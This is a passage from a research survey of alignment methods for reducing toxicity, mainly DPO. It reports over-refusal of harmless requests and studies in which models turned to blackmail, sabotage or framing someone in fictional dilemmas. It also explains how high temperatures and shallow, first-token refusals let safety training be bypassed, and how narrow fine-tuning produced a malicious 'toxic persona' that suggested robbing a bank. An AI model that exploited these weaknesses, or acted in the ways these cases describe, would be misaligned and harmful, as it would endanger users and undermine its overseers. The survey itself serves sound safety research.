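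The most serious result comes from an experiment in safety training, which used DPO to try to strengthen two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a second model classified each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one reply was a refusal, it was marked as the preferred one. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so most of the examples taught the model to prefer one refusal to another.

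| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These results are for the training requests, and the drop on new requests was similar. The training had no other goal, such as keeping the models helpful, that could explain the drop.

Training only on the 5% of examples with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores made DPO raise refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a standard supervised loss on the preferred replies also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Training on a separate set of human-labeled replies from various models caused no displacement.

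This limits the objection. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where probability may move to other good replies. It may also explain why DPO worked so well for Li and colleagues, whose pairs each set a toxic text against a non-toxic one. For a developer who wants to reduce toxicity, the lesson is to compare replies that clearly differ in toxicity and to check the actual output instead of relying on the loss.

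### Written principles and safe completions

Rafailov and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a variant in which a language model, instead of people, chooses between replies using a set of rules that people have written. For toxicity, a rule might be to prefer the reply that criticises an argument without insulting the person. Everything after the comparison stays the same, including the reward loss, the penalty and the formula for π*. A written rule is easier to inspect and revise than thousands of separate human choices, but if the judging model misreads the rule, its errors go into the training data.

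Anthropic calls its written principles for its Claude models a constitution. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the kind of testing and safety report that developers publish with new models, Anthropic reports that the model follows the constitution better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

OpenAI's recent system cards put more emphasis on safe completions, replies that give as much help as the company's rules allow, so that the model isn't limited to full compliance or refusal. If a user asks for an abusive message to a landlord about a broken boiler, a safe completion could be a firm complaint without the abuse. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI groups its main content tests under the heading of safe completions.

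### What recent system cards report on hate and harassment

OpenAI tests its models on hateful content with its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. The score is the share of replies that do not break the company's content policy. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI gives these scores for hate:

| Model | Hate score |
|---|---|
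| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.982 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.965 |

The newer models score slightly lower, but the differences may be tiny in practice. The figures are consistent with a test of as few as 57 conversations, in which Sol would have failed once and Luna twice.

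In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI explains that it built the benchmark around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent average use. A score of 0.965 therefore doesn't mean that 3.5% of ordinary replies are hateful. The score is also based on OpenAI's policy, which a rude reply may not break, rather than on toxicity as Perspective API measures it.

Scores from different system cards are not comparable either. GPT-5.5 Instant has a perfect score in the August table, but OpenAI gave it 0.827 for hate in its own system card. OpenAI warns that its datasets, policies and grading methods change over time. The GPT-5.5 Instant tests ran without the extra filters used in the finished product, so they show the effect of training alone.

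Some cards also cover harassment. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that carries out tasks for users, scored 0.803 on threatening harassment, compared with 0.672 for the earlier model o3. ChatGPT agent also scored higher on threatening hate (0.891 compared with 0.746) and non-violent hate (0.926 compared with 0.840). Threatening harassment was the hardest of the eleven categories for both systems.

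### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all these tests but would be useless. Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is a particular risk with toxicity because many legitimate tasks involve offensive words. A moderator may want help sorting abusive comments, a teacher may ask why a word is a slur, and a novelist may need offensive dialogue for a cruel character. If annotators always prefer a refusal when a slur appears, the reward model may learn to favor refusal whenever the word appears, regardless of the request's purpose.

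Even a model that rarely refuses harmless requests can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 asks for abusive text, and a model refuses 99% of those requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It will refuse about ten harmless requests for every abusive one it refuses.

Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. On tests of coding requests related to hacking, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Better training can reduce both errors, however. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent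 model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the areas its usage policy covers, though their responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects.

Developers still have to choose which requests a model should refuse, and they change that choice between releases. In his review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's account that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after tests showed that the models had become less resistant to prompts designed to get around their safety training.

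## What does DPO change inside the model?

DPO makes toxic text less likely through a very large number of very small changes inside the model. Training leaves the parts of the network that promote swearwords almost intact, but they respond less strongly to the same prompts. Researchers found this mainly by comparing small models before and after DPO training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. An early study attributed the reduction in toxicity to a small set of "toxic neurons", but a later one found that these neurons account for less than a quarter of it.

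### The running state and the neurons that write to it

A language model's hidden state is a running total known as the residual stream. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the state is a vector of 1,024 numbers, and each of the 24 layers adds its output to this vector. The model then computes each token's logit by comparing the final state with that token's stored vector.

Part of each layer is a block of neurons, 4,096 of them in GPT-2 medium. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it responds, and a value vector v, which determines what it adds. If the current state is x, the neuron's activation is

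m = f(k · x)

where f is a fixed function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into small negative numbers. The neuron then adds m × v to the state. If e is a token's stored vector, the direct effect is to multiply that token's weight in the softmax by exp(m × (e · v)).

Suppose e · v is 2 for a swearword. The neuron multiplies the swearword's weight by 2.7 when its activation m is 0.5, but by only 1.2 when m is 0.1. A network can therefore become less toxic if m falls, even if v stays the same.

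To find the neurons involved in toxicity, researchers need a direction that represents it, which they get from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labeled for toxicity, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state, so its weights form a direction that the team could compare with each neuron's value vector. The tokens closest to that direction are nearly all obscene.

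### Toxic neurons that respond less

Lee and colleagues picked the 128 neurons in GPT-2 medium whose value vectors pointed closest to the probe's direction. Some of these vectors have a recognisable theme. One promotes words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", another promotes "delusional" and "arrogant", and another promotes sexual terms. To test whether such vectors produce toxic text, the team subtracted one of them from the model's final state while it continued the 1,199 "challenging" prompts in Gehman and colleagues' dataset. The mean Perspective API score fell from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245.

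They then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations, each pair starting from a Wikipedia sentence. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own greedy output. The rejected one came from PPLM, the gradient method for steering text, which they had set to produce toxic text. DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

DPO barely changed the weights. For every set of weights in the network, including the toxic neurons' value vectors, the cosine similarity between the old and new versions was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. But the toxic neurons' activations dropped. Lee and colleagues attribute this to tiny changes in many earlier neurons, which add up to an offset that moves the state away from the key vectors that trigger the toxic neurons. They suspect the changes are small and spread across many neurons because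 DPO's objective penalises departures from the reference model.

In one of the paper's examples, the model continues a prompt about a woman who is "full of" something. DPO moved a swearword from the most probable next token to the third, behind "it" and "herself". Greedy decoding now gives a clean sentence, but sampling can still draw the swearword, and top-k sampling with k = 3 would keep it as a candidate.

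Researchers concluded that DPO bypasses the model's capability for toxic text without removing it. They restored the toxic behaviour in the trained model, which is strong evidence that the capability was still there.

### Most of the effect lies elsewhere

A drop in the toxic neurons' activations doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from those neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) measured their share in four models. Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, is also an author of this one. The team used the same kind of training pairs and the same 1,199 prompts, with greedy decoding and 20-token continuations.

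The team's test was activation patching, which copies activations from one version of a model into another. They recorded each neuron's average activation in the DPO version, then ran the original model with a chosen group of neurons fixed at those averages and everything else left alone. If that group accounts for DPO's effect, the patched model's output should be about as non-toxic as the DPO version's.

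| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

For Llama, DPO lowered the score by 0.255, while patching the toxic neurons lowered it by 0.008. Toxic neurons explain the largest share of the drop in GPT-2 medium, the model the explanation was developed on, but even there they explain only a quarter of it. The share is smaller under a stricter definition that counts only neurons whose value vectors clearly promote a toxic word. Llama has seven of these, and they explain 2% of its drop.

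These scores come from Detoxify, so they can't be compared with the Perspective API scores in the earlier study. The paper's appendix also gives 0.221 for Mistral after DPO, but the percentages in its main text fit 0.191.

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues looked at every neuron. If w is the probe's direction, a neuron's contribution to toxicity is m × (v · w). Some value vectors point along w and others point away from it, in an "anti-toxic" direction. Activations can also be positive or negative. That gives four groups of neurons whose contribution DPO can lower, as these invented numbers illustrate:

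| Value vector | v · w | Activation, before and after | Contribution, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive activation | 1 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.50, 0.48 |
| Toxic, negative activation | 1 | −0.10, −0.12 | −0.10, −0.12 |
| Anti-toxic, positive activation | −1 | 0.50, 0.52 | −0.50, −0.52 |
| Anti-toxic, negative activation | −1 | −0.10, −0.08 | 0.10, 0.08 |

Each change is tiny, but a model has many neurons. In Llama, the four groups contain 239,460 neurons in total, split almost equally. The earlier account covered only neurons of the kind in the top row.

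Patching all four groups lowered toxicity to 0.139 for GPT-2 medium and 0.138 for Mistral, below the levels DPO achieved. For Llama and Gemma, it lowered toxicity to 0.278 and 0.260, slightly above DPO's levels. Patching can reduce toxicity more than DPO does because DPO also increases the toxic contribution of 42% to 48% of neurons. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in every model, for example from 0.488 to 0.686 in Gemma.

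Patching the four groups should make the text less toxic, because they were chosen as the neurons whose contribution fell. The size of the drop in toxicity is more informative, because it shows that small shifts in a large population of neurons can reproduce DPO's effect, while a few hundred conspicuous neurons can't.

The four groups also depend on treating toxicity as one direction. When the team tried three directions for GPT-2 medium, roughly covering obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms, about 75% of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. The groups usefully describe DPO's effect on one probe, but they are probably not natural parts of the network.

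### Imitating DPO without training

If this account is right, a similar pattern of small shifts should reduce toxicity without any training. Yang and colleagues tested this on the 55% of neurons that lined up best with the probe. They lowered the activations of toxic-aligned neurons by 1% and raised those of anti-toxic neurons by 1%.

The edit brought Llama's toxicity to 0.241, the same as DPO. It reduced toxicity more than DPO on the other models, slightly on GPT-2 medium (0.203 versus 0.210) and clearly on Mistral (0.125 versus 0.191). Applying the edit to 80% of the neurons cut Llama's toxicity to 0.045.

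The loss in language quality depends on the measure. Llama's perplexity stayed at about 7 with the 55% edit but roughly doubled to 15 after DPO. The models also continued Wikipedia sentences and received an F1 score for how much their words overlapped with the real continuation. Llama scored 0.221 after DPO, 0.196 with the 55% edit, and 0.186 when the edit covered 80% of the neurons. F1 also fell for GPT-2 medium and Gemma.

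A cruder version found the toxic direction without a probe, by subtracting the average vector of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks", from the average vector of five swearwords. Using 60% of the neurons, this version beat DPO on Gemma and Mistral and came close on the other two models. Like the decoding-time methods, both edits work only while the software applies them.

### DPO as a noisy way to remove a direction

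Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, changed the weights directly. Their method, ProFS, starts from the same kind of pairs and assumes that the internal states for a toxic text and its non-toxic partner have this form:

toxic state = a₁μ + toxic part + context + noise

non-toxic state = a₂μ + context + noise

Here μ is an average direction that mostly reflects common words and punctuation, and a₁ and a₂ are its strengths in the two texts. Subtracting one state from the other cancels the shared context. The method then removes whatever lies along μ and uses a standard matrix technique, singular value decomposition, to find the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences. In GPT-2 medium, the top two matched swearwords, while the next two matched topics such as politics. If P is the projection onto the toxic directions,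 the edit to each weight matrix W is

W_new = (I − P) W

so the edited neurons can no longer write anything along those directions.

In a simplified model with a single weight matrix, the team shows that DPO's first training step contains the same toxic part, mixed with μ and noise. DPO has to average the noise away over many examples, whereas ProFS filters it out at once. The team also computed DPO's first step in GPT-2 medium and found that it overlapped with the toxic directions far more than a random matrix did, especially in later layers and with more examples. This supports the comparison for the start of training, but a full run has thousands of steps, and the simplified model gives little information about their combined effect.

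On GPT-2 medium, the mean Detoxify score was 48.0% for the original model, about 36% after DPO and 26.8% after the edit. Perplexity was 29.7, 29.9 and 32.5, respectively. The edit used far less data than DPO, 500 pairs compared with 2,000, but this was a weak test of DPO because Lee and colleagues trained on about 6,000 pairs before their model stopped improving, and their toxicity score fell by more than half. DExperts, the decoding method that uses a polite and an abusive helper model, reached 13.9% in the same comparison, but its text was less fluent and generation was slower.

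ProFS is much less sensitive to wrong labels than DPO. Swapping the toxic and non-toxic texts in a pair changes the difference t to −t, but ProFS uses only the sum of the products t tᵀ, which stays the same. Uppaal and colleagues mislabelled half of the pairs and got almost the same result with ProFS, while DPO made the model more toxic as labelling errors increased. The trade-off is that ProFS can only delete a direction and can't push text towards its polite end, as DPO does by raising the activations of anti-toxic neurons.

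An effect spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons is compatible with a handful of toxic directions, because many neurons can each add a little along those directions.

### Suppressed or erased?

The evidence from both neuron studies suggests that DPO makes the components that produce toxic text less active but doesn't remove them. This also fits DPO's loss, which doesn't reward removing anything.

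Later work on other models mostly supports this. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) applied DPO to the base model Gemma 3 1B, and the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%. They then trained new probes on the tuned model's internal states, which scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of toxic from non-toxic replies, so the signal was weaker but still there. The result comes from a single training run and 100 test prompts. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method for erasing knowledge worked poorly when adapted to toxicity, and instead uses an objective that covers several layers because toxicity is spread across them.

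Results vary more across studies of preference training in general. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) found the effect concentrated in one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B, but used only 80 preference pairs. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. All six methods preserved most of the original model's internal features, but the changes differed between model families, so detailed findings about one model may not apply to another.

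Developers who want erasure need a different objective from DPO's. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, train a small classifier to tell toxic from non-toxic continuations using the language model's internal states, while training the language model to make the classifier fail. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions on non-toxic text close to the original's. With GPT-2 small, toxicity on the team's own paired test data was 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO. They tested no models larger than Gemma 2B.

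A probe that still detects toxicity is weaker evidence of suppression than it may seem, because recognising an insult and writing one are different abilities. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that models could lose much of their ability to produce harmful replies and still recognise and explain harm. Lee and colleagues provide stronger evidence for suppression, because they could bring the toxic text itself back.

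That evidence comes from small models, with at most 8 billion parameters in the neuron studies. The researchers relied on automatic scores and on pairs of texts in which the toxic one was generated with PPLM. Their use of 20-token continuations is a particular weakness, because earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues suggests that alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Probes and neurons identified by swearwords may also miss contempt expressed in ordinary words.

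In models of up to 32 billion parameters, Orgad and colleagues found that the weights harmful replies depend on were more separate from those behind ordinary abilities in aligned models than in base models. They tracked this separation through successive stages of training in OLMo 3 7B. Before DPO it largely reflected refusals, and from the DPO stage onwards it went beyond them. Alignment thus seems to reorganise the harmful capability to some extent rather than only cover it up, though it leaves the capability in place. However, the team measured compliance with harmful requests, and unrequested insults may depend on different weights.

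## Does alignment hold when sampling settings, prompts or later training change?

Alignment works by changing a model's probabilities, so anything that changes them again can undo part of it. Raising the temperature turns some refusals into answers. Hostile prompts still draw toxic replies from aligned models, and later training on unrelated material such as mathematics or computer code can make a model more toxic or even malicious. The measured effects range from losing a few refusals in a hundred to doubling toxicity. Most of the evidence comes from open models much smaller than those behind the leading chat assistants.

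### What a higher temperature does to an aligned model

In the two-reply example, tuning at β = 0.5 lowered the insult's probability from 0.60 to 0.17. Sampling at temperature T = 2 raises it to √0.17 / (√0.17 + √0.83) = 0.31. The probability increases by a larger factor after stronger tuning. At β = 0.1, the model returned the insult about 68 times in a million replies, and at T = 2 it would do so about 8,200 times.

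The formula for the tuned model shows why:

[π_ref × exp(r/β)]^(1/T) = π_ref^(1/T) × exp(r/(βT))

Doubling the temperature has the same effect on the reward term as doubling β, so a user who raises T from 1 to 2 halves the influence that the reward had in training. (This is exact only for one-token replies. In longer ones, the temperature acts on each token separately.)

For years, high temperatures posed little risk of abusive output, because text sampled at T = 2 was mostly gibberish. Suppose an aligned model receives an abusive request. It gives a probability of 0.90 to the first token of a refusal and 0.05 to "Sure", and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over 50,000 unsuitable tokens. At T = 2, the unsuitable tokens together have about 98% of the probability, so the reply is useless but rarely abusive. Newer truncation methods such as min-p remove these unlikely tokens, which makes text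 sampled at high temperatures readable, including any abusive replies. If min-p is applied after the temperature and removes tokens less than 0.1 times as likely as the top token, only the refusal token and "Sure" remain, and "Sure" now has a probability of 0.19. At T = 1, the same setting would have removed "Sure" as well.

### How many refusals survive

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how sampling affects refusals in seven open chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. They first found the prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten replies to each prompt at several temperatures, with truncation, and had three classifier models vote on whether each reply was a refusal.

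At a temperature of 2, the models still refused 91.9% of the time on average. The lowest rate was 84.0%, for the largest model, Qwen3.8 27B, on prompts that imitate real attempts to get round safety training. For 14.5% to 38% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent reply that didn't refuse.

If every sample had the same 8.1% chance of failing, about 57% of prompts would fail at least once in ten tries. The observed share is lower, partly because the 8.1% includes some incoherent text, which counts as neither a refusal nor a coherent answer. The rest of the gap suggests that failures cluster on a minority of prompts, as toxic continuations did in the base models.

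A model that stops refusing a prompt does not always give a harmful reply. Harmless replies also seem unlikely to become harmful when the sampling temperature is raised. Among prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples at a temperature of 2 were harmful.

### Checking for a refusal before sampling

Howard and colleagues' remedy, refusal-gated decoding, uses greedy decoding to make the decision and hot sampling to write the answer:

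1. The software processes the prompt once and stores the intermediate calculations.
2. It generates a reply greedily, one token at a time, and after each token compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. A lone "I" is still compatible with "I cannot help".
3. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the software throws it away and samples a fresh reply from the stored prompt at the high temperature.
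4. If the text still matches when the greedy reply ends, the user gets that reply, which is a complete refusal.

Because the software discards the trial text, the decision depends only on the prompt, and every reply it goes on to sample has exactly the distribution it would have had without the check.

The method raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. Because most answers diverge from a refusal within a few tokens, the check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for prompts that the model didn't refuse. Generating a full greedy reply first would nearly double that response time.

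Most of the remaining failures come from the list of openings used to recognise refusals. For Qwen2.5 7B, the software missed 20.3% of the greedy refusals, usually because their wording wasn't on the list, and about a fifth of those prompts then got a response that wasn't a refusal. The method also preserves only the decisions the model already makes under greedy decoding, so it doesn't help when the greedy reply is harmful, and it preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests along with justified ones.

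### The same request, a different verdict

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters at ordinary temperatures. The models answered 876 harmful requests under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws). Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different labels under different settings.

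The seed alone accounts for much of this. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed between seeds at a fixed temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Some labels changed even at T = 0, where decoding is greedy and they should stay the same. Larsen attributes these changes to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge, so some of the instability at higher temperatures must also be noise. Instability also varied greatly with the type of request. In Larsen's detailed study of Llama, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A model that responds inconsistently to requests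 for song lyrics may still respond consistently to requests for hate speech.

Contrary to the expected pattern, full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the higher temperature may have produced less coherent replies that failed to engage with the request. But T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and current chat models usually write readable text at that setting.

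Another possible explanation is arithmetic. Raising the temperature makes the more probable decision less likely. When the temperature doubles, a 10% chance of compliance rises to 25% and a 90% chance falls to 75%. The overall compliance rate can therefore fall if the model was already likely to comply with some requests. Howard and colleagues' main measure covers only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so it can detect lost refusals but not new ones.

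Both studies measure refusals rather than toxic wording. Their results are good evidence that sampling settings affect alignment, but they don't show how often the models produce toxic text.

### Alignment acts mostly on the first few tokens

Refusals are vulnerable to sampling partly because they depend heavily on their first few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave unaligned base models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B produced harmful replies 68.6% of the time when it could start freely, but 2.1% of the time when its replies were forced to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining seldom go on to help.

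Alignment can therefore appear to work even if it changes little more than the first few words of a model's responses. To test whether this happens in real aligned models, the researchers fed harmful answers to the aligned and base versions of Llama and Gemma and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

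Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example replies don't start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so supervised training contains no examples of this. In RLHF, the model learns from its own replies. Once nearly all of them open with a refusal, harmful continuations are rare, so the reward model has almost none to penalise.

This explains how a single unlucky draw can matter. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts began with the same four words, "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those still refused in different words. The others no longer matched any known refusal, and the model had little further training to return it to one. People who want harmful output can exploit the same weakness deliberately.

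Developers can extend alignment further into a reply by training on examples that begin with harmful text and then turn to a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that this often made models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. Models already seem to have the information they need to recover partway through a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when software inserts the marker that opens an assistant's turn into the middle of such a reply, the model's hidden state at that marker distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, and the distinction becomes clearer the longer the reply has run.

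It is unclear how far the first-token finding applies to toxicity, since these tests concern harmful instructions. Li and colleagues' DPO training, which didn't rely on refusals, lowered toxicity across 20-token continuations. A reply can also open politely and become insulting later, and alignment that acts only on the opening would offer little protection against that.

### Hostile prompts

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, tested four instruction-tuned models on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements whose toxicity is mostly implicit. Between 33.7% and 39.5% of the replies scored above 0.5 on Perspective API. This was a deliberate stress test, and the rate depends on the prompts. For Llama 3.2 3B, one of the four models, it was 33.7% on one test set and 26.8% on another.

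Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave toxic replies 39.5% of the time, even though it could recognize toxic text. When the researchers asked it to classify ToxiGen sentences, it missed none of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others.

The researchers used this ability to build training data. Each model first listed warning words from its own output. When a listed word appeared during generation, the model checked whether the sentence was toxic and, if so, rewrote it. DPO then used the rewritten sentences as preferred texts and the originals as rejected texts. Toxic replies fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33.7% to 8.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. The most toxic reply from every model still scored above 0.90, so the training did not remove extreme replies.

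### Training a model to reason

Many developers now train aligned models further to work through problems step by step. Kini and colleagues compared the ordinary instruction-tuned models discussed earlier with matched reasoning versions on the same 1,200 toxic prompts. The developers had made the reasoning versions in three ways: supervised training on worked solutions, reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output.

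| Version | Expected toxicity, neutral instruction | Expected toxicity, instruction forbidding toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Supervised reasoning | 41.9% | 40.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.4% | 20.9% |
| Distillation | 20.3% | 13.8% |

Supervised reasoning training more than doubled toxicity, and instructing the models to avoid toxic output then had almost no effect. Distillation hardly changed toxicity or the effect of the instruction. Toxicity also rose after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and a model trained on programming problems showed a similar increase.

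Kini and colleagues suggest that the training moves models away from their aligned starting point, and that its objective does nothing to protect the behaviour that alignment installed. They measured this movement with KL divergence on small models. On toxic prompts with a neutral instruction, the divergence was 474 for supervised training, 357 for distillation and 346 for reinforcement learning. Supervised training caused the largest divergence and the largest rise in toxicity, but distillation raised toxicity much less than reinforcement learning did despite moving the model slightly further, so the direction of the change apparently matters as well as its size. Long chains of reasoning also inflate the divergence, since small differences at each token add up.

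The team tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and scored only their final answers. Developers who include safety examples in reasoning training may avoid the problem, so the comparison shows a risk of one kind of training and doesn't measure how today's leading reasoning models behave.

### A "toxic persona" after narrow training

Later training can also cause harmful behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training content. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on subjects such as health, law or car maintenance. One model trained on wrong car advice told a user who needed money quickly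 to consider robbing a bank.

The team used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This second network represents the model's internal activity as a small number of active features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. The team picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the harmful training, then added each one to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misbehaviour.

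The most powerful feature normally activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, while subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several other strong features were related to sarcasm.

The researchers' explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a villainous one makes bad advice more probable, which reduces the training penalty, but it also strengthens that character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Their search of a million web documents for text linked to those features retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination. What a model learns from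 web text thus seems able to produce toxic output even after alignment, as the studies of DPO's effect on neurons suggest.

The toxic persona's activity may give early warning of misalignment. It rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the team's behavioural test still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

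Retraining on good examples can reverse some or most of the damage. Wang and colleagues brought a model trained on insecure code almost back to normal with about 120 examples of secure code. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) report a weaker recovery in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested them on prompts meant to provoke insults, stereotypes and harmful advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71. Retraining on the correct answers lowered it only to 0.43, although the largest model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.18.

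The studies' measures partly explain the difference. Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, which reveals occasional failures that an average would hide. Their prompts are also more closely related to toxicity than the test used by Wang and colleagues, who looked for malicious intent and illegal or unethical advice.

### Which alignment training carries over

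Developers can't train on every situation, so they need alignment that extends to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

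A very different dataset did equally well with 3 million tokens. In it, a user faces an ethical problem and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant itself never has to resist temptation. Training on this dataset also gave better results than training on the dilemmas in a broad automated audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the replies was essential. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

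In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging compared with Kini and colleagues' results.

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on the behaviour that its original training text makes likely. Sonnet 4, for instance, behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The study didn't measure toxic wording. If the same pattern holds there, training on pairs built from a toxicity benchmark could improve the benchmark score while barely changing behaviour elsewhere, and developers should test with prompts unlike those in the training data.

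### Grok in July 2025

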